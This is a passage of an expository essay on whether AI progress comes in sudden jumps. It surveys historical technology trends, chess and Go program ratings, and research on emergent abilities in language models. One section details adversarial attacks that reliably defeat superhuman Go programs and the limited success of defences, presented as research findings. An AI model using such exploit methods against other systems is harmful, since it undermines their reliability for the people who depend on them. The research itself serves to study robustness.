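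Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. For superconductors, the rate rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. So a jump may be a reason to expect faster progress afterward, even if it doesn't help much in predicting the size of the next jump. Grace made this observation quickly and thought it needed checking before anyone relied on it.

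Korzekwa, who also worked on the survey, noticed that major advances often follow lesser-known ones. For example, the argon flash of the 1940s, an explosive light source far brighter than anything earlier, came before the laser in 1960. The argon flash is not a precursor of the laser in the sense used here, because the two produce light in entirely different ways. Korzekwa suggested that the whole pattern may arise because technology was speeding up for most of the period from 1700 to 1950, so nearly any advance in those years came after unusually fast progress. He gave a roughly 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns was mostly wrong.

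### Sempere's count of fifty technologies

AI Impacts had searched for technologies that jumped, so Sempere tried a sample that wasn't selected for jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies, such as candles, roller coasters and radar, from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. He read about each one, usually in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether it had ever jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the sample.

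This method avoids the bias toward technologies with good data, but it depends heavily on one person's judgement. In the comments, a researcher from the AI Impacts project partly checked the results. The project had investigated eight of the same technologies, including seven that Sempere had listed as plausibly having big jumps. It found jumps in three, all large and robust. If the same proportion held for all 12 of his big jumps, about five would be confirmed, or 10% of the sample. Sempere had guessed that a third would be, which gives 8%.

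He also estimated how long a technology takes to jump. The average was 88 years, leaving out printing and counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. That is roughly a 1% chance per year for a technology that jumps at all.

Rohin Shah thought 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a technology's history, but repeated that a jump just as AI reaches human level is much less likely. By Sempere's figures, a technology that will jump at some time has a 1% chance of doing so each year, or about 5% in a given five-year period. If only 24% of technologies ever jump, the chance that an arbitrary technology jumps in that period is little more than 1%, which is lower than the 5% Shah used as his starting point.

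Shah also favored a lower estimate because people have put great effort into AI for decades, and because the jump Yudkowsky has in mind is far larger than most on Sempere's list. He doubted several of the 12 as well. Petroleum use rose quickly, for instance, but that happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one, and it does not show that people's ability to heat their homes or travel jumped too. Sempere started from about a 10% chance of a large robust jump and raised his estimate to 30% for AI, partly because he thought the language model GPT-3 might have been a jump. He said he had not made this adjustment in a principled way.

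A commenter on Sempere's post argued that it missed the point, because a few specialists may watch a number rise smoothly for years while everyone else has no idea what is coming. European ships improved gradually, for example, but that gave the Aztecs no warning. This is a fair objection to treating smooth graphs as proof that people will have warning, though it matters less to someone who is already watching the graph.

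### Robin Hanson on lumpiness

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about this in 2008, argues that the history of innovation in general should guide expectations for AI. Most progress comes from many small improvements, with a few larger ones. Hanson calls this unevenness "lumpiness" and thinks it is broadly similar across fields. He would therefore need a specific reason to expect one advance in AI to outweigh all the rest.

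The AI Impacts figures support his description of the past. Even in trends chosen because they might contain jumps, large robust jumps accounted for only about a seventh of the progress on average.

Yudkowsky replies that this record covers only innovations made by human brains, which hardly changed over the period. An AI that improves AI would change what does the innovating. He thinks the last comparable change was the arrival of humans, and that nobody could have predicted its effects from the pace of innovation among earlier animals.

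AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines this and other reasons to treat AI as an exception. It finds none of them convincing, but considers the question open. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a person can do intellectually.) On self-improvement, its reply is that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple idea, so finding it would produce a jump, but few of the many simple ideas people have found before caused jumps. A third is that developers could run huge numbers of copies of the first AGI at once. That is true of all software, and a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse and already had many copies.

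Hanson's argument works well for the ordinary advances that make up most of AI research. It is weaker for AI that does the research itself, because there are no earlier examples of such machines. And even if AI were exactly as lumpy as other technologies, knowing that most steps are small would not show how large the largest will be.

### Why small jumps say little about the largest

For some quantities, a modest sample gives a good idea of the extremes. Suppose the chance that a jump exceeds size x falls exponentially, as e⁻ˣ. The largest of ten jumps will then typically be about 2.3, and the largest of 1,000 about 6.9, only three times as large.

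Other quantities have a heavy tail, which means that very large values are rare but much less rare than this. For example, suppose the smallest jump has size 1 and the chance that a jump exceeds size x is x⁻ᵃ, where a is a fixed number. Among N jumps, the expected number larger than x is then N × x⁻ᵃ. This equals one when x is N^(1/a), so the largest jump is roughly that size. If a is 1, the largest of ten jumps is about 10 and the largest of 1,000 is about 1,000. If a is 2, the largest of 1,000 is only about 32.

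The size of the largest jump therefore depends heavily on a, which a forecaster has to estimate from the jumps seen so far. The usual estimate from n jumps has a typical error of about a/√n. With ten jumps and an estimate of 1, the error is about 0.32, so the true value could easily be 1.32 or 0.68. The largest of 1,000 jumps would be about 190 if a is 1.32 and about 26,000 if it is 0.68. A hundred jumps would narrow this range to between about 530 and 2,200.

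Even someone who knew a exactly could not predict the largest jump well, because it also depends on luck. If a is 1, the largest of 1,000 jumps has a 10% chance of being below about 430 and a 10% chance of being above about 9,500.

Grace asked whether the sizes of steps in a trend follow a recognisable distribution, which might help identify trends likely to have large jumps, but she did not try to answer. The survey's figures look heavy-tailed. Its 88 jumps came from 63 events, of which 29 caused a jump of more than 100 years and ten caused one of more than 1,000. About a third to a half of the events remain each time the size goes up tenfold, which corresponds to a value of *a* near 0.4, counting in units of ten years.

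With that value, the formula predicts that the largest of the 63 jumps would be around 300,000 years. Increasing a to 0.5 lowers the prediction to 40,000 years. The largest jump in the survey was the Eiffel Tower's, at a little over 9,000 years, though it shrinks to 54 years when the comparison starts in the 1870s. A forecaster who had seen only the smaller jumps would have been right to expect some very large ones, but could have overestimated the largest by a factor of thirty.

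## Computer chess and Go

Programs that play board games can play each other thousands of times under fixed rules, so their progress is easier to measure than that of ships and buildings, which set new records only every few years. Chess programs improved steadily for decades, even around 1997, when a machine first beat the world champion in a full match. Go programs also improved fairly steadily until 2015, but then made about 16 years' worth of progress in two years.

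### Elo ratings and handicap stones

Chess players and programmers measure strength with Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%. A rating depends on the pool of opponents, so a rating of 3,000 in Go cannot be compared with a rating of 3,000 in chess.

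In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number that makes the game even measures the gap between the players. Amateur ranks rise through the kyu grades and then from 1 dan upward, and are about one stone apart. Professionals have their own dan ranks, which are much closer together. One amateur rank is worth roughly 230 Elo points, so a player one rank stronger should win about 79% of games without a handicap.

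### The chess trend

For decades, strong chess programs had the same two main parts. An evaluation function scored each position using features that experts had chosen, such as the pieces each side had left and king safety. A search looked ahead through millions of moves and replies for the line with the best score. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a very similar design to Stockfish, a champion program of 2016 (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

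*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) reports that the best chess programs gained roughly 40 Elo points a year from 1960 to the mid-1990s and 50 a year from 1985 to 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tests programs on standard computers, and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008, when the association switched to faster computers and began testing a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3. The average program gained 120 points at the switch.

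Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine, so the Swedish list does not directly measure its strength. But Grace also reprints a longer chart that includes Deep Blue, and describes progress as steady for many decades before 2008. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that winning one six-game match did not show that Deep Blue was stronger overall than Kasparov. On the Swedish list, no program passed Kasparov's best rating of 2,851 until 2006.

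The trend gave a reasonable idea of when this would happen. The best programs had ratings of around 2,000 in 1980. Gaining 40 to 50 points a year, they would have reached 2,851 between 1997 and 2001. The rates come partly from later years, so this is not a true forecast, but these dates are within a decade of both the match and the 2006 crossing.

Neural networks did not produce a large jump in chess either. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of only 100 Elo points, or two years of progress. *Truth from Zero* (2017) notes that many people criticised the match conditions, which gave Stockfish exactly one minute for each move, however easy or critical.

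By the time Stockfish's rating was near 3,400, chess programs had little room for a sudden jump. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, cites an estimate that perfect play would rate around 3,600. Even a perfect program would have been only four years ahead of trend. The steady rise in chess ratings in the last years of the record is therefore weak evidence that new methods bring gradual progress.

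### Go before AlphaGo

Hand-made evaluation worked badly in Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it. Programs improved by instead using Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many quick simulated games from the current position and spends more of them on the moves that have been winning.

Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year, though unevenly. In one series of matches against strong young players, the handicap programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not fall over another three years. The program Zen19 rose by nearly one dan a year on a popular Go server between 2009 and 2013.

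A few people used this trend to make forecasts. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports that Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated it in 2011 and expected programs to overtake the best humans in four years, which was one year too early. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, thought it would take another decade. Brundage knew of no careful survey of experts, so we can't tell from Coulom's remark what most of them expected.

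A smaller surprise also came just before the large one. Progress had slowed for a few years before two programs began using neural networks. Facebook's darkforest gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Anyone following these programs could see that neural networks worked in Go, but not how strong they would make the programs.

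### AlphaGo and its successors

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined tree search with two neural networks. A policy network suggested promising moves, and a value network estimated who was winning. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

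AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how a single network began with random play. A search guided by the network usually found better moves than the network did alone, so the network learned to predict the search's choices, along with the winner of each game. The improved network then made the next search stronger. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days, and it beat the next-best program, AlphaGo Master, 89 games to 11.

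The ratings below come from that paper, except for Crazy Stone's, which is approximate and comes from a chart by Google DeepMind (2017). The last column converts each program's lead over Crazy Stone into years, at the earlier rate of about 200 points a year.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone (years of progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Before AlphaGo | about 1,900 | – |
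| AlphaGo, Fan Hui match | October 2015 | 3,144 | 6 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol match | March 2016 | 3,739 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 15 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 16 |

More than 60% of the gain came after the match against Fan Hui.

Hardware explains much of the first version's lead. Brundage points out that AlphaGo's rating ranged from around 2,200 with one graphics chip to well over 3,000 on its largest cluster of 280. With one chip, it was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. Hardware explains less of AlphaGo Zero's lead, at least during play, because it ran on four specialised chips where the Lee Sedol version had used 48.

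### How far ahead of the trend

In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated the size of the jump in Go performance. He put AlphaGo Zero (which he called AlphaZero) about 3,200 Elo points above the Go programs of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the trend rate of 200 points a year. Only five years had passed, so by his estimate the program was 11 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts measures discontinuities in the same way.

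He subtracted at least two more years for the extra hardware used in play. Grace's figures suggest that doubling a Go program's computing power adds roughly 100 Elo points, so two years of progress equals about four doublings, or 16 times the power. He also thought self-play exaggerates Elo differences among the strongest programs. These corrections lowered the estimate to seven to nine years, but his final guess was about ten, up from five earlier in the same conversation.

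In the original figures, AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is nearly 3,300 points above Crazy Stone's, which supports a gap of about 3,200. The starting date is less certain. If DeepMind tested a 2015 version of Crazy Stone, only two years had passed, and the jump would be 14 years without correcting for hardware. The earlier rate of progress, one stone a year, is 230 Elo points rather than 200, which would reduce Christiano's estimate from 11 years to about nine. The jump was therefore close to the ten-year minimum for AI Impacts' moderate category and far below the 100-year minimum for a large one.

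Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's use of stones as a unit. He asked what the chess record would look like in pawn handicaps, and worried that someone had searched for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable in hindsight. He thought going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano replied that he used "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of the earlier trend predated AlphaGo.

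This answers the objection to his calculation, because dividing both the gap and the yearly rate by 230 leaves the number of years unchanged. A jump in skill could still fail to show up in actual handicaps. Yudkowsky said he would not have been shocked to learn that a perfect player could not give Lee Sedol nine stones and win. If that is true, no program could ever be nine stones ahead of him, however large its Elo lead. The study of sudden abilities in language models has a similar measurement problem.

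Yudkowsky also used AlphaGo as evidence for the jump view. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argued that it added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go. He said its technical precursors would not have appeared as a smooth lead-up on a graph of playing strength. This is largely right, although darkforest and the experimental Zen had already shown some of the gain from neural networks.

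Christiano attributed the jump in Go to very few people having worked on it. Grace's report supports this, since it found that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the programs. Brundage, by contrast, puts AlphaGo's team at 15 to 20 people. Chess, which had attracted far more work, had no comparable jump. That fits Christiano's claim that crowded fields progress more smoothly, but chess programs were also much closer to perfect play by the time neural networks arrived.

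### From Go to other tasks

The day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Brundage extrapolated the relationship between its hardware and its rating. He found that more hardware and thinking time might be enough to reach about 3,500, roughly Lee's level, and gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. The version that played was rated 3,739, and it also had better algorithms. Extrapolating from small machines worked well here because the task stayed the same.

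The method also carried over quickly to other board games. AlphaZero appeared two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper and used almost the same method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and it overtook Elmo, a champion shogi program, after less than two hours. Training was this fast because it used a great deal of computing, with thousands of specialised chips generating the practice games.

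Chess, shogi and Go have exact rules and a definite result, so a program can play millions of practice games and learn how each one ended. DeepMind's MuZero, published in *Nature* in 2020, planned without the rules and learned both Atari video games and the three board games. Poker programs that beat professionals used a different approach.

In 2016, Brundage also asked whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon used its huge datasets and similar methods to build an assistant that was very good with language, a question he found difficult to answer. Fluent language models arrived within a few years, but they learned mainly by predicting human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero had used no human examples. DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's way of learning to advanced mathematics in 2024, about seven years after AlphaZero. It trained by writing proofs that a computer could check, so the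 task still had an exact test of success.

Go was a good sign that neural networks could do more than people expected, but a poor guide to which method would work on broader tasks, or when. Christiano agreed in 2021 that if AI improved AI in the way AlphaZero improved at games, progress would be extremely fast. But in most research, unlike in games, no fixed rule determines whether each attempt succeeded.

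### Weak players that beat strong programs

The Go programs also had a serious weakness that their ratings did not reveal. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary learned only from games against fixed copies of KataGo, and could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

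The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. This second adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

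Human amateurs can beat this adversary. But an Elo rating calculated only from its games against KataGo would be about 600 points above KataGo's, because the formula assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out.

Researchers had already seen a similar failure in weaker systems. In 2020 Gleave and others trained adversaries that beat simulated humanoid fighters, but those fighters were below human level, so the weakness might have disappeared as AI improved. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly to test this, and found that the weakness remained. The earlier failure correctly suggested that a much stronger system could fail too, but it didn't show which positions would defeat it.

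A smaller clue in Go itself was that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late in its training. A ladder is a capturing sequence that can zigzag across the whole board, and human beginners learn it early. KataGo's developer added a special input for ladders, which helped with ladders but not with rings of stones.

Later attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added hand-made examples of the attack to the program's practice games. The second alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design that builds up from local patterns, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

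| Defence | Win rate of a new adversary | Search steps per move by the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-made examples, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of retraining, first new adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of retraining, second new adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo needs only 64 search steps to play at a superhuman level, so none of these programs was weak in ordinary play. The defences made some attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096. But most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring attack. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, said the same of two of them. The 91% result came from a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not legally recapture.

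The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the main cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2024) are more hopeful about changing the network. They combined convolutional and transformer designs and reduced the measured chance of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%, but they measured this on 24 games from the original attack. Tseng and colleagues found that training a program to resist a known attack is fairly easy, but that resisting new attacks is difficult.

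The transformer program misjudged rings of stones even on an 11-by-11 board, so a small test could have exposed the fault if somebody had known what to look for. But finding new attacks takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as retraining KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less computing power, or training programs against a wider variety of opponents so that the programs encounter such strategies before an adversary uses them.

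## Language-model abilities that appear suddenly

A sudden improvement in a language model, as in a Go program, can come from the system itself or from the way people measure it. Researchers have argued about which explanation is right since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

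### The 2022 findings

One of Wei and colleagues' examples was the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores, which began at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a family of Google models, made a similar jump on the same test, but only at 68 billion. They warned that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data, for example, may lower it.

A failure at one size also led researchers to doubt a design that later worked. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its design or its training on predicting text from left to right, and proposed a model that reads in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which also worked from left to right, beat chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times as much training compute as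 the largest GPT-3.

Some training methods also worked at first only in large models. In one experiment, researchers trained models further on tasks phrased as instructions to improve their ability to follow new ones. The training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at this and helped only models with around 100 billion. A developer who had tried it only on the smaller models would probably have dropped it. Other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design, so the early failures did not show that the method needed a huge model.

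### How the scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

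| Accuracy per token | Average number of tokens right, out of 10 | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The model gains three correct tokens per answer between the first two rows, but the share of correct answers rises by only 11 percentage points. Between the last two rows, it gains less than one correct token per answer, yet the share rises by 55 points.

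Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they marked whole answers right or wrong, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, and performance improved steadily with model size.

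Tests with few questions can also exaggerate a jump. A model that gets half its tokens right will get about one in a thousand ten-token answers right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more test questions, they found that even the smallest GPT-3 model they tested got a small share of the arithmetic right.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match a target exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. This percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that used these two rules. Their direct check is more convincing. They took multiple-choice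 tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, larger models assigned higher probabilities to the right answers even while scores stayed near chance. But the researchers could not tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

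Someone who needs a ten-digit phone number has no use for nine correct digits, so the jump in usefulness can be real even when the scoring rule causes it. Tracking accuracy per token can help people forecast the jump, much as Fermi's team plotted a quotient that fell steadily while the neutron count shot up. The per-token forecast has to be precise, though, especially for long answers. If a forecaster expects a model to get 95% of tokens right and it gets 97%, the forecast for entirely correct ten-token answers is 60% when the true figure is 74%. For 100-token answers, the forecast is 0.6% and the true figure is 4.8%, eight times as high.

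### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Some jumps remain under smoother scoring. The best-documented case is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score. All three began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues scored models by probability and also found that a jump remained on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

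Snell and colleagues describe this kind of change as a line that is flat and then slopes upward. The rise may be gradual, but it is still hard to forecast. While every model scores at chance, there is no rate of improvement to extrapolate, and the scores don't show whether they will ever improve.

A task can also be impossible for models below a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, which depends on the problem's difficulty. Changing the scoring rule would not let a model with too few layers solve it. So some jumps do not come from the scoring rule, and Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that all of them do. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary tasks, because people rarely know how many layers those tasks require.

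### Luck in training

Most studies of emergent abilities compare one model of each size. This can mislead, because two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can have different abilities. Training starts from random weights and takes examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add, using 200 random seeds for each model size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers to see whether the models had learned a general method. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that did well and another that mostly failed. The share of successful runs generally rose gradually with size, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model per size would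 probably see the most common result.

Suppose 20% of small runs and 90% of large runs learn a task. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 72% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, which looks like a sudden new ability. Both succeed 18% of the time, which looks like no change, and both fail 8% of the time. In the remaining 2%, only the small model succeeds. A single small run can therefore make an ability look impossible at a size where it is merely uncommon, or more reliable than it is.

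Zhao and colleagues found a real threshold in the addition task. No run succeeded in the smallest models, and the first very successful runs appeared suddenly when the models had three layers. Most runs succeeded only in considerably larger models, so someone relying on one run per size would probably have overestimated the size at which the threshold occurs. On a counting task, widening the models first lowered the share of successful runs and then raised it. The average score also fell and then recovered, even though the successful runs kept improving.

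The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule alone did not create them.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5, a public model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They did this 80 times for each of several training mixtures of news articles and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every model scored close to zero because it did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some models still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or more. A model three times as large consistently scored that high at 10%.

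These runs all started from the same trained model, so they may understate or overstate the variation between models trained separately from scratch. They still suggest that MMLU scores can jump because a model may know some of the material but get no credit until it learns to answer with one of the listed options.

### What changes inside the model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal change behind sudden jumps in ability. They used Pythia, a family of public language models with copies, called checkpoints, saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size.

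In one task, the researchers gave a model a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token. The model succeeded if it rated the missing token as the most likely to come next. Some of the smaller models never learned this, while all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied by random seed. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't explain the jump.

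The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much the processing of each token draws on each earlier token. Before the jump, two of the important heads drew on the earlier tokens about equally. Afterward, one drew mainly on the previous token, and the other on the token the model needed to copy. Together they let the model find the matching place in the first string and repeat what came next.

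To check whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that could do the task with the one just before it. They ran the text through the later checkpoint and recorded every head's attention pattern. They then ran the same text through the earlier checkpoint, replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. They repeated this for each head and picked the 16 that made the most difference, leaving out heads that had only shifted their attention toward the first token.

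Replacing all 16 patterns at once gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability, and replacing fewer helped less. So the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed to do the task, but its heads were not yet attending to the right tokens. The researchers found similar jumps in three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing which of two people to name at the end of a sentence.

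The test explains a jump but can't predict one, because the replacement patterns come from a model that already has the ability. It also reaches back only one checkpoint, at most 1,000 of the training run's 143,000 steps. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills were elementary, so more complex abilities in large models may develop differently.

Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial tasks with a known correct attention pattern. In one, the model had to predict how a row of coloured cells would change under rules that depended only on neighbouring cells. Models learned this fairly easily for short rows, but progress became more abrupt as the rows got longer. With 512 cells, no model made any progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed the attention heads toward the right cells, a model learned the 512-cell version almost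 immediately. Success on short rows was therefore a poor guide to long ones. The kind of rule had not changed, but the model had to find the same few relevant cells among many more.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a sudden rise in a score is not enough to count as emergence. They would reserve the word for cases in which a system also develops a new internal organisation that permits a simpler description of what it does. A test score alone can't show whether this has happened. The paired attention heads are a small example of the kind of evidence Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

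### Why averages can stay smooth

Language models improve smoothly on average even though they learn some skills abruptly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains this by supposing that a model's ability is made up of many separate skills, each of which it has either learned or not. If a model needs 1,000 equally common skills, learning one of them improves its average by only a thousandth of the total possible gain, but takes it from failure to success on a test of that skill.

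Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 small puzzles. In each, a network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to determine whether three particular positions contained an odd or even number of ones. The positions differed from puzzle to puzzle, and the network had to find them. The most common puzzle appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common. Larger networks solved more of the puzzles, roughly in order of how common they were. Networks learned a given puzzle only above a fairly sharp size threshold, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly as networks grew.

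In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 similar puzzles. The loss on each puzzle dropped sharply, but the average loss fell over a period 22.6 times as long as the typical drop on a single puzzle.

Michaud and colleagues examined how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted individual tokens in real text. A few predictions improved sharply at one size, but most improved at several sizes, as expected if each prediction draws on several skills. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how loss falls as models grow, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training.

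If the theory is broadly right, surprises should be common on narrow tasks and rare in broad averages. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that any one skill will improve smoothly. A model could learn a rare and dangerous skill without noticeably changing its average loss.

The average itself can jump if many tasks depend on the same missing skill. Minniti and colleagues built 32 puzzles. To solve each one, a network had to learn a part unique to that puzzle and a part shared with other puzzles. In the example they describe, the loss fell when the network learned the unique part, levelled off, and fell again when the network learned the shared part. Any other puzzle for which the network lacked only the shared part would have improved at the same moment.

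The average score on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects from mathematics to law, jumped with scale, although an average over so many subjects might be expected to rise smoothly. Wei and colleagues found that models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better on average than guessing, while those of 70 to 280 billion did much better. One possible reason is that all the subjects use the same multiple-choice format, so a model that can't handle the format will fail in all of them. Krakauer and colleagues also mention that some researchers think many emergent abilities come from larger models being better at using the examples in a prompt, which would help with a wide range of tasks at once.

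This bears on the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expects AI's ability to do AI research to rise continuously, which is plausible if research depends on many skills that models learn at different times. A large jump would be more likely if most of those skills were of little use until models learned one particular skill. The MMLU result shows that such a bottleneck can exist even in a broad test. But learning to answer in the right format probably raised the models' scores more than their usefulness, so the result only weakly supports the kind of jump Yudkowsky has in mind.

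### Detecting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would appear, using only models that did not yet have it. They fine-tuned these models, which means they trained them further on examples of a particular task. A fine-tuned model can often do a task that the original model can't, and with more examples, even weaker models can learn to do it.

They fitted each test score with the formula

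score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

where L is the model's pretraining loss and B is roughly the score from guessing. E is the loss at which the score begins to rise, and A is how steeply it rises after that. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, on different numbers of examples, D, and found that E followed the curve

E = k × (log D)ᵃ + C

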